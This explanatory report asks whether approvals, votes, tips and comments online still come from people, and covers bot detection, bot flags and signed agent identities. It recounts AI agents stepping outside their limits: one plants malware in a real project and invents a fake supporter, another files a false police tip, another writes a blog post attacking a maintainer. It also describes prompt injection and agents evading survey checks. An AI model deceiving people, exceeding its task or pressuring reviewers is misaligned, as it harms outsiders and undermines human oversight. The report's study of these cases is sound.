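A check of behaviour alone also cannot distinguish between two different programs that behave identically. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with unapproved agents on company computers, calls such programs behavioural twins. If one twin is an agent and the other is not, the check must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program. According to the paper, real agents and ordinary automation differ in ways that a more detailed check could measure. The same reasoning applies to people and agents on a website. The more alike they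 behave, the more people a check must flag to catch a given share of agents.

### What a detection rate means for 1,000 approvals

If agents gave 100 of 1,000 approvals and people gave the other 900, a check that wrongly flags 2% of people's approvals will flag 18 of them, whatever its detection rate. The table shows what happens to the rest at several detection rates. It includes 35%, the estimate above for a single behavioural task; the other rates are illustrative.

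| Detection rate | Approvals flagged | People among them | Agents that pass | Agents' share of accepted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 113 | 18 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 35% | 53 | 18 | 65 | 6.9% |
| 16% | 34 | 18 | 84 | 8.7% |
| 0% | 18 | 18 | 100 | 10.2% |

If the check catches 95% of agent approvals, it cuts agents' share of the approvals the project accepts as human from 10% to 0.6%. If it catches only 16%, that share falls to just 8.7%, and more than half of the approvals it flags come from people. If it catches none, the record is slightly worse than it would be with no check, because the check removes only genuine approvals.

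In general, if *q* is the share of approvals that come from agents, *d* is the detection rate and *e* is the share of people wrongly flagged, then the agents' share of the approvals the project accepts is *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)].

When agents are rare, most flags can be wrong even if detection is good. With 10 agents among the 1,000 approvals, a check that detects 95% of agents would flag nine or ten of them and about 20 people. A project that automatically rejected flagged approvals would discard about two human decisions for every agent approval it stopped. Asking for further confirmation would be fairer, provided that agents cannot supply it.

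The 2% in this example is an assumption, since Roundtable's benchmark did not measure false positives. Some companies publish much lower figures for their own products. According to AIMultiple, the security company DataDome puts its rate below 0.01%, meaning that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge. At that rate, the example would probably have no false positives. But a company can lower its false positives by flagging fewer visitors overall, including agents, so the figure is hard to interpret without the detection rate for agents at the same setting.

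Failures can also cluster, which an average detection rate doesn't show. At 95% detection, the example lets through five agents out of 100, but in the October benchmark reCAPTCHA v3 missed the same scripted bot in every trial. If that bot had sent all 100 automated approvals, they would probably all have passed. A single operator running many copies of the same software could therefore get far more through than the average suggests. Votes and comments are especially exposed because one operator can send so many.

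When a check mistakes an agent for a person, the error is hard to discover afterwards. People can complain if the site rejects their approval, but nobody complains when an agent passes. Fortune (2026) reports a similar problem with estimates of bot traffic, which count only visits from bots that identify themselves as automated or match a known pattern. An agent that a check misses is counted as a person in the statistics.

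### When an agent inherits a person's trust

Hidden checks that use account history were built largely to catch strangers. If a criminal logs in with Ben's stolen password, the unfamiliar computer is good reason for suspicion. When Ben himself logs in from his usual laptop, Google's Account defense can recognise it as a device marked as trusted after he passed a two-factor login, so the site can skip further checks.

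Ben's own agent may benefit from the same recognition when it works in his browser, because it uses his laptop and an account he has already logged in to. Nothing has been stolen, so a system that looks for account takeovers has none to find.

Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, explain Cloudflare's idea of trust with a story about a doorbell. Someone rings it repeatedly late at night, which is alarming until the camera shows your best friend from next door. You open the door because you know who is there. A website has no equivalent of the camera. It can recognise Ben's account and browser, but these look the same whether Ben or his agent is using them.

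Ben and his agent are almost the reverse of what *Detecting Shadow AI* calls behavioural twins. They are different actors who share one identity on the site, so the site can distinguish them only by their behaviour. If they also behave similarly, the site cannot tell them apart unless the agent declares itself.

Checking the whole session is the most promising response, because it can detect a switch between human and agent partway through. Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across about 73,000 customer domains in 24 hours, and that behaviour often shifted from human to agent and back within a session, which suggests that mixed sessions are common. They do not say how often Precursor correctly identifies these shifts or how often it mistakes a person for an agent.

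Even if a session check is accurate, a website might not use it to stop the agent. Lee and Elmore give the example of a mixed session in which a shopper browses a store and then lets an assistant handle the checkout, and they warn site owners against blocking such visits by mistake. That is sensible advice for a shop, which wants the sale whether a person or an agent completes it. But a software project that requires Ben's review needs to know who submitted a particular approval, and his agent could have approved Ana's change during a session in which Ben did most of the work.

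Precursor was not designed to answer that question. To protect privacy, Cloudflare does not show customers the behavioural signals or tie them to login identities, according to Elmore and Wolters. Customers do get scores and an overview of each session, so the project could refuse an approval that arrived with a low score. To do more, it would have to save the score from the moment of approval alongside Ben's name. A low score would be a good reason to ask Ben whether he had approved the change himself. A high score's value as evidence depends on how often the check detects an agent working in its owner's browser. Roundtable's benchmark included tools that take over a person's browser, but it gives only one overall rate for each check. If the rate for agents like Ben's is near zero, a high score would barely help show whether Ben or his agent approved the change.

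## What do bot flags and signed agent identities establish?

Hidden checks try to infer whether software is operating an account, but an agent's operator could simply declare it. One way is a bot flag, which marks an account or message as automated. Another is a digital signature on each request the agent sends, which lets a website confirm whose system sent it.

An account with a bot flag almost certainly belongs to software, because people seldom gain anything by posing as programs. A missing flag is weaker evidence, because the account may belong to a person or to an agent that nobody has flagged.

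As with hidden checks, a site does not know how many agents remain unflagged. Operators who want to distort a vote are probably less likely than others to flag their agents. Someone who wants fifty extra votes loses all fifty if the site ignores votes from flagged accounts, while someone whose agent corrects spelling mistakes loses little by flagging it. Discarding flagged accounts' votes therefore mostly removes votes from agents whose operators were not trying to distort the count.

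### How platforms assign flags

GitHub automatically flags programs registered as GitHub Apps, which act under names ending in "[bot]". Machine accounts are run by software but look like anyone else's unless their owners disclose this in the name or profile. An app can also act for a user with that user's permission, and GitHub then shows the user as the author, with the app's icon beside their picture. No icon appears if an agent works through the user's own browser session.

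The English Wikipedia gives its bot flag only to bots that volunteers have approved. To get approval, the operator describes the task to a group of experienced editors and usually runs a supervised trial. The flag hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so that people who patrol the list can concentrate on other edits. This reduced scrutiny gives operators of useful bots a reason to apply. Administrators can block an unapproved bot, but only after someone notices it.

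Editors who use software to suggest changes, and check each one themselves, generally don't need Wikipedia's bot flag. The rule depends on whether a person decides about each edit, which matters more for an oversight signal than whether software was involved.

Reddit bots often identify themselves in the text of their comments. AutoModerator, the site's own moderation tool, ends its standard notices with a line saying that it is a bot. Readers understand the line immediately, but it appears only because whoever set up the bot included it.

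X lets account holders turn on a label that marks an account as automated and names the account that manages it. Its rules allow some automation but prohibit automated accounts that don't comply with its developer policy. The rules also make users responsible for any outside application they authorise to use their accounts. If Ben lets an agent post for him, he is responsible for the posts, but his followers won't see the label unless he turns it on.

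All four platforms can deal with software whose operator cooperates, but none of these flags would reveal an undisclosed agent that joined a discussion or a code project through an ordinary account.

### When X asks for proof of a person

X also looks for undeclared automated accounts. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That figure does not show how many similar accounts remained.

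In October, X added liveness checks, which look for a living person in front of the device, as a step between suspecting an account and removing it. If an account's activity suggests that a bot may be running it, X can ask the user for a selfie video or a successful Face ID or Touch ID scan, as Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). X also plans to let people pass by waving a hand in front of the camera.

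An unflagged account is normally presumed to be a person's, but a liveness check requires a suspected account to supply evidence of this. X says it "may ask" an account for the check if its systems notice "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). An agent that those systems miss may therefore never be asked.

A successful check, like a solved CAPTCHA, applies only to the moment when it is completed. It does not show who wrote the posts that raised suspicion or who will write the next ones. Face ID and Touch ID report to an app only that a face or finger matched one stored on the device. They do not identify the person, so they cannot show that two accounts have different owners.

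Some of the accounts X challenges will belong to people. In *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します*, the Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026) announced in October that they were giving up their activity on X because it had not recognised them as human. A false positive can therefore lead a person to leave the site altogether, though one person's report doesn't show how often the check fails.

X had wrongly flagged people before it introduced the check. In March 2026, many users complained that X had banned them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had only liked or reposted posts or kept a quiet private account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, later confirmed that a faulty spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). A quick way to prove that a person is present is better than an automatic ban followed by an automatic rejection of the appeal, but it could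 help only people who are able and willing to use a camera or a fingerprint reader.

Hutchinson notes that X has launched its own Grok bot accounts, named after its AI model, and suggests that these may have made the bot problem worse. X is therefore trying to separate the automated accounts it permits from those it doesn't, rather than keep the site for people alone.

### The iLands agents

In September 2026, agents from a platform called iLands showed both the uses and the limits of disclosure. People create agents on iLands, and the platform gives each one a lasting identity, a memory and the means to work on the internet. Each agent has a balance of tokens, which it spends by acting and can top up by earning money.

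The platform had more than 27,000 agents, according to a statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026). Each agent used about 230 tokens a day on average, and Tang valued 1,000 tokens at roughly one dollar of computing. An average agent therefore used about 23 cents of computing a day, and a new one could run for two to six weeks on its starting balance of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. At that rate, keeping 1,000 agents active for a month would cost about $6,900.

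Many of the agents looked for work by emailing strangers. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, estimated that he received about 40 emails in a week, nearly all of which began by mentioning his research. Others offered to check facts for $20 or to describe surveillance footage, as Koebler reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026).

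These agents generally disclosed what they were. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the emails the news site Futurism received were labeled in the subject line as coming from an "AI agent". Such a flag can protect the meaning of a signal without reducing the amount of unwanted mail. If the agents had not disclosed what they were, 40 messages under 40 different names might have looked to Sebo like a surge of public interest in his work. The disclosure let him interpret the messages correctly, but he still had to deal with all of them.

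The disclosure was also useful only where it appeared, and it was easily lost when an agent used another site. Tangermann found that the agents had human names and that the profile picture of one, called Yun, appeared to show a child. iLands said in August that more than 700 of its agents had their own accounts on X. Someone who met Yun there would not see an email's subject line and would have to rely on whatever the profile disclosed.

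Knowing that a message came from iLands did not show who, if anyone, had decided to send it. According to Koebler, Tang told Sebo that the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. People had set up the agents, but if Tang is right, none of them had chosen Sebo as a recipient. iLands responded by adding an unsubscribe option and reviewing its limits on how often agents could write.

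Having a person approve new members checks even accounts that carry no flag. The Wandering Shop, a small community on the social network Mastodon, used this method against a related problem. In September, a moderator who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) described a wave of spam registrations on other servers and linked to an article about iLands. The moderator wrote that The Wandering Shop had escaped the wave because new members have to "knock first" and wait for approval. This is one moderator's explanation, and a site with millions of members could not easily copy the method.

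### Agent accounts in company directories

Inside a company, an administrator can record that an account belongs to an agent when creating it. Microsoft's Entra, a directory that many organisations use to manage logins, offers a type of user account for agents. Much like an employee's account, it can have a mailbox and belong to groups, which lets an agent use software built for people. The account has no password and signs in through a separate agent identity linked to it, so administrators can trace its activity to a particular agent.

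Administrators can decide which groups the agent's account may join and which applications it may use, and they can block its sign-ins or disable it. Entra also doesn't let them give it the most powerful administrative roles. These controls are stronger than a flag on a public website because the company owns the directory and can refuse access to any account it didn't create.

Entra does not control how other applications interpret an agent's account. If a payment system accepts a release from any member of a group called "finance approvers", and someone adds an agent's account to that group, the system may count the agent's release as an employee's. Entra still records that the account belongs to an agent, but this protects the payment only if the payment system checks that record. Keeping agents out of the group would be simpler than relying on that check.

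Rules for agent accounts also don't cover agents that have no account of their own. An organisation could have a complete and accurate register of its agent accounts and still receive approvals from agents working under employees' names.

### How a site checks a signed request

Websites have traditionally identified bots by their internet addresses and by a line of text in which the visiting program names itself. Any program can put any name in that line. Cloudflare's proposed principles for responsible AI bots include that they identify themselves truthfully and eventually use cryptography to do so.

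The leading method is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own web domain.
2. When the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the address of the site and has an expiry time.
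3. The site obtains the public key and checks that it matches the signature. The public key is enough to check a signature but not to create one.
4. The site applies its own policy to that operator, for example by allowing the request, limiting it or refusing it.

Because the signature covers the site's address and soon expires, someone who copied it could not use it on a different site or a week later. A valid signature is therefore much better evidence of origin than a name the program gives itself. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, compares the signature to a passport and adds that its usefulness depends on how many sites accept it.

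OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS and Cloudflare sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). These are some of the largest operators, but the list does not show what share of agent traffic is signed.

Cloudflare also keeps a directory of operators it recognises. Its older category of "verified bots" covers helpful programs such as search engine crawlers. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that Cloudflare added "signed agents" because bots now also take directions from individual users. An operator applies through a form, and Cloudflare then recognises the agent by its signature. Large customers can set one rule for all signed agents, as they can for verified bots.

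Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signing but criticises Cloudflare's directory. To be listed, operators must meet Cloudflare's policies and a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if their traffic goes quiet. The article describes these rules as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. An unlisted agent is therefore not necessarily hiding its identity, since it may belong to a small operator who was willing to identify it but did not qualify.

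A Web Bot Auth signature verifies which agent or operator sent a request, but not what kind of entity controlled it, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACAPTCHA*. A person, a simple script and an AI agent can all hold the same credential. Some agent services also let users take over the remote browser, for instance to type a password. A click the user makes could then leave the operator's servers with the same signature as a click the agent makes.

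The draft standard also requires the signature to cover the site's address, but not the content of a comment or the decision to approve a change. A valid signature on an approval would show that the operator's system had sent something to the project at that time. The project would need its own records to establish what the request contained, and other evidence to establish why the agent sent it.

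### From the operator to the user

One operator may serve millions of people, so a site can learn little about any of them from the operator's signature alone. If one user of Meta's Muse posts abuse, the site may have to choose between tolerating it and blocking everyone who uses Muse.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes this problem and proposes that the companies involved solve it together. Its author, Bryan Becker, lists 14 difficulties that agents create for websites, such as disputed purchases and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports his argument that users and sites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent stands between them.

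Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy called the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the agent's other users. A hash is a string of characters computed from other data, such as an account number, and it can stand for the account without showing the number.

The identifier is useful for enforcement, because a ban can follow the user who caused the trouble. It is less useful for counting people, because it stands for an account, and one person could have accounts with both Muse and OpenAI's dots. Two different identifiers would not show that two different people had voted.

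There are no common rules yet for passing on this kind of information. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which is meant to take proposals to standards bodies including the IETF, but it did not name the members. The main proposals concern agents that run on an operator's computers. Rijo notes that Cloudflare treats agents running on the user's own machine separately. An agent in Ben's browser runs on his own machine.

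The payments industry has moved faster, perhaps because merchants lose money directly when an order goes wrong. According to Fortune, Cloudflare announced cloudflare.pay in August 2026, which lets a merchant confirm that an agent is acting for a person and gives the agent a wallet to spend from. World's AgentKit links an agent to someone who has shown that they are a real person.

### Is "human or bot?" the wrong question?

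Cloudflare argues that websites should stop focusing on whether a visitor is human, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A concert ticket seller, for example, wants to know whether a visitor is hoarding tickets. An AI assistant that buys two seats for its owner causes no more harm than the owner would, but someone who hires people to buy hundreds of tickets causes harm even though every buyer is human.

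Judy Winn, head of information security at the South African company Peach Payments, makes a similar case for shops. She would replace "prove you're human" with "Prove you're an authorised agent acting within scope" (Davison, 2026, *‘Prove you're human’ is the wrong security question in agentic commerce*). In her view, a merchant should ask who the agent is, who gave it authority, how far that authority extends and how the owner can withdraw it.

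This argument is persuasive for purchases. A person can authorise an agent to spend up to $50 on groceries and accept responsibility for the bill. The merchant needs a valid payment and someone responsible for it, but does not need the customer to have considered each item.

An authorised agent can still do things its owner did not authorise. Winn gives the example of an attacker who hides text in a product description that leads an agent to triple an order and change the delivery address. This is called prompt injection. The agent's signature is still valid and its owner did authorise it, so the merchant sees a trusted customer. Winn says companies have tested few defences in live payment systems.

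Asking whose agent is visiting also reduces privacy. According to Cloudflare, existing systems achieve only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Large operators can give up anonymity because they gain reliable access in return, but people who read the news, directly or through an assistant, have better reasons to keep it.

Cloudflare favours anonymous tokens for those visitors. Under a standard called Privacy Pass, one organisation checks something about a visitor, such as whether they solved a challenge, and a trusted issuer then supplies tokens. The visitor's software later gives a token to a website, which can confirm that the token is genuine but cannot use it to link the visit to earlier ones. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day. However, an issuer that has given a visitor 100 tokens cannot cancel the other 98 if the visitor misbehaves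 after using two.

Anonymous tokens can help a site limit traffic, but they do not establish that a human made a request. A token can show that someone passed a check before the visit. Cloudflare expects both browsers and AI assistants to hold and present these tokens, so a token does not show who is acting now. Cloudflare also warns that a system built to prove one property could later force visitors to prove others, such as owning an approved device.

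Its argument starts from the needs of website owners, who mostly want to prevent abuse and keep paying customers. Cloudflare sells services to those owners, including tools for managing agents. Oversight signals such as votes and approvals can have a different purpose, so the question that is useful for a shop may not be the right one for them.

Public comments fall in between. If a woman tells her agent to object to a proposed rule and it submits one objection in her name, that arguably adds one genuine opinion to the total, as a signed form letter does. The agency would need to know whose agent sent the comment, that she asked for it, and that she hasn't already commented through another agent. Whether she submitted it herself matters much less. A signature and a Hashed User ID would provide only part of this information, because neither shows what she asked for or whether she has a second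 account elsewhere.

Code review is harder to delegate, because Ana's project needs Ben's own judgement, and he does not provide it by permitting an agent to approve changes. Identifying more clearly whose agent approved a change would make the record more precise, but Ben still would not have reviewed the change.

Signing can still help Ana's project by showing when software submitted an approval, though its promoters emphasise a different benefit. Without it, Ana can see only whose account gave the approval. If Ben's agent runs on a company's servers and signs its requests, the hosting site could detect the signature and withhold the approval until Ben confirms it, while still letting the agent read code and write comments without interruption.

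That rule would catch only agents whose operators cooperate. An unsigned approval might come from Ben, from an agent in his browser or from an agent whose operator doesn't sign. Treating every unsigned approval as human would repeat the error of treating every unflagged account as a person's. It would also give anyone who wants an agent's approval to count a reason to choose an agent that doesn't sign.

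### When people can pose as agents

A declaration that software controls an account can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, vote and interact, and two comparable services. None of the three had a way to check that its users were agents, so a person could take part as one. The lack of a check doesn't show how many people did.

The reliability of a "bot" or "human" label depends on who benefits from it. A bot flag is good evidence on most sites because people there have no reason to claim to be software. On Moltbook they do, because only agents are supposed to join. A person might pose as an agent out of curiosity, to mislead agents, or to make agents' behaviour look more remarkable than it is.

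Official systems can have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues report that Google has extended reCAPTCHA to judge agents' intentions, but that it relies on what traffic declares about itself to decide which traffic counts as "agentic". They also found that several homemade tests for agents use tasks, such as decoding text, that a ten-line script could do. Passing these tests shows that a program is involved, but not that it is a capable agent.

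Their own proposal, ACAPTCHA, turns the original CAPTCHA around by using a task that agents find easy and people cannot finish in time. The visitor has to follow written instructions through several linked steps, which requires taking actions, reasoning and remembering earlier steps. The time limit, τ, lies well above the time an agent needs and well below the time a person needs:

*T*(agent) ≪ τ ≪ *T*(human)

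A script should fail the test because it cannot interpret the instructions, and a person should fail because they read too slowly. The evaluation used real agents but represented people with a simulation based on models of human thinking, so the results are preliminary, especially on how reliably the test would exclude real people.

Even a perfect test for agents would have the same gap as a CAPTCHA, because a person could have an agent complete it and then tell the agent what to post or how to vote. The test would show that a capable agent was present, but not whether the post or vote reflected the agent's opinion or the person's. Anyone using a vote on Moltbook as evidence of what AI agents prefer would need to know both.

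## Where have agents already supplied signals meant to come from people?

Software has already supplied endorsements of code, a witness's tip to the police, stories of personal experience and comments on proposed rules that were meant to come from people. Sometimes an agent did this without instructions. In other cases people decided to do it and used AI or simpler automation. This is more serious than people posing as agents, as some may do on Moltbook, which seldom damages an oversight signal.

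### Invented supporters for malicious code

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In late July 2026, it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

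Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to break into a small test network, but a mistake in the instructions put the intended route off limits. The agent first tried approaches within the rules. When these failed, it decided to place malware in a public GitHub project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, expecting a machine in the test network to download it. It submitted a malicious pull request and emailed the maintainers as if it were a human user. It then invented a second person and used that identity to vouch for the change by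 email and endorse it in the public discussion.

The endorsements should have come from people. They were a small Sybil attack aimed at one maintainer's judgement rather than at a count. They had no formal weight, since only a maintainer could accept the change, but a maintainer who hears from two apparently unconnected users may reasonably take a request more seriously.

The attempt failed because the maintainer examined the code and refused to approve it. An outside developer also opened other code from the agent in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." It kept pressing the maintainers until it used up its computing allowance and the run ended.

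Refusing the code did not require knowing whether the contributor was a person, because the code was harmful whoever wrote it. Code review has this advantage over a vote or a rating, where often the only thing to inspect is who gave it. But AISI warned that in several cases agents were only narrowly stopped, that this depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

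AISI noticed the problem separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity dated back to 25 July. The team had general network monitoring but nothing built to monitor the agents' actions in real time.

An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An account that appears to have a single author may therefore have been used by several agents in turn.

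### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It says the public cannot buy the models in this configuration. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI accepts that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

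Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the experiment's design. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*), "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

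AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the model's alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Both organisations replayed the run with simulated websites instead of the real internet.

In Anthropic's replays from early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. A similar edit had little effect once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays without the edit, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

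*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version, which resumed the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary. The researchers added facts to that summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such additions, the agent continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

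When asked directly about the same situation, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions. It also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The reasons that the researchers judged clearly invalid were all reasons to think he was simulated.

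The two sets of replays are consistent with each other if the timing of a warning matters. A reminder sharply reduced attacks when it came before the agent had settled on a plan, but had little effect afterwards. The people who receive an agent's messages usually encounter it after it has settled on a plan, so a maintainer who explains that he is a real volunteer may be doing so hours too late to change what the agent does.

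AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 0% to 8%. In some runs, models also invented an identity or tried to influence a human reviewer. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. Ordinary sign-up checks may therefore have prevented some attempts that the model would otherwise have made.

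Newer Anthropic models did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues hesitate to attribute this to better alignment, because those models also recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. Anthropic lists limits of its own work, including that an AI model simulated the outside world in its longer replays.

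### A witness who did not exist

On 18 July 2026, ten days before AISI's alarm, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a Philadelphia Police Department form that asks the public for information about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

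The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms.

A tip like this has value only if a person saw something. Unlike code, it cannot be judged on its merits, so detectives have to find the witness to learn whether it is true. The form required no account, so no bot flag or account history could have helped.

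A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached an investigator, apparently without anyone realising an AI had written it. Philadelphia police learned of its origin only because Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department criticised the company for taking more than two months to report it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

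### The agent that complained about its reviewer

The matplotlib dispute of February 2026 happened on a real project, not in a test. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the charting library faster. The project had reserved that task for newcomers learning to contribute, and it expected a person who understood the code to take responsibility for any AI-assisted change. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer, saw from the agent's website that it was an AI agent and closed the pull request.

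Disclosure and review worked as intended here. The agent's website identified it as an agent, so the project could apply its rule and did not accept the code. But neither disclosure nor review protected Shambaugh from the agent's blog post, which drew on a search of his past contributions and accused him of prejudice and of guarding his own position. The agent later posted an apology.

The post was written as a complaint about a gatekeeper, which is a kind of oversight signal. Open-source projects rely on contributors to speak up when maintainers treat people unfairly, and readers take such complaints seriously because they assume a person with a grievance wrote them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

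It is less clear who decided to publish the attack than in the AISI case, where the institute has a complete record of the run. The agent's operator later said anonymously that they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted on its own, and its long stretch of activity through day and night is consistent with that. But the operator had given the agent a written personality that included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down, so the agent may have been following general instructions even if nobody ordered the post.

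### Invented experience on Change My View

The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's Change My View forum was different because people planned it and looked at every message. Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a delta to replies that change their mind. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the university used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model first estimated the age, gender, politics and other traits of the person being replied to, based on what they had written on Reddit.

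The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. That comparison is weak because the human figure came from ordinary forum comments, many of them written in a hurry, not from people asked to argue as well as they could. The draft never went through peer review, and after the dispute the team decided not to publish it.

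The deltas were real human signals, since actual posters decided that their minds had changed. But the testimony behind the arguments misled them, because a claim of personal experience is evidence only if someone had that experience.

According to the draft, no forum user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The moderators found out when the researchers told them in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members the following month. Reddit said its systems had caught many of the accounts, and it banned the rest.

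The researchers defended the work by saying that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such comments can be. They also said that one of them had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The moderators replied that members had not volunteered as research subjects, and that the team had switched from the general arguments first approved to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. The committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

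The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Both sides agreed that a person had read every comment before it was posted. That review could catch abusive language, but any personal history generated by a language model was still fictional.

### Surveys that software can answer

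An opinion poll depends on human answers even more than a discussion does, because its only purpose is to measure what people think. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent to test whether the usual protections would detect it. He published the results in the journal PNAS in November 2025, in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*.

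Survey designers include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to remove people who click without reading. Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It also kept its answers consistent with an assigned age, education and political outlook. Each completed survey cost about five US cents, while a human participant typically earns around $1.50.

Survey designers meant attention checks to catch careless people by testing whether they had read the question. The checks were a poor defence against language models from the start, because a model always processes the text.

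A few false answers can change a close result. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead amounts to 30 people, so adding 31 false respondents who back the rival would reverse the order (ignoring the adjustments pollsters make afterwards). Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

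The study shows what an AI respondent can do with a questionnaire, but not whether anyone has altered a published poll this way or how many such respondents are already in commercial panels, the pools of volunteers that pollsters sample from.

People using AI to answer for them is better documented. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of online workers given a summarising task had used a language model for it, though only 44 workers took part. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants from an online recruitment service reported using AI to help with open-ended survey questions. The participants in both studies were real people, so a check that each account belonged to a person would have accepted them.

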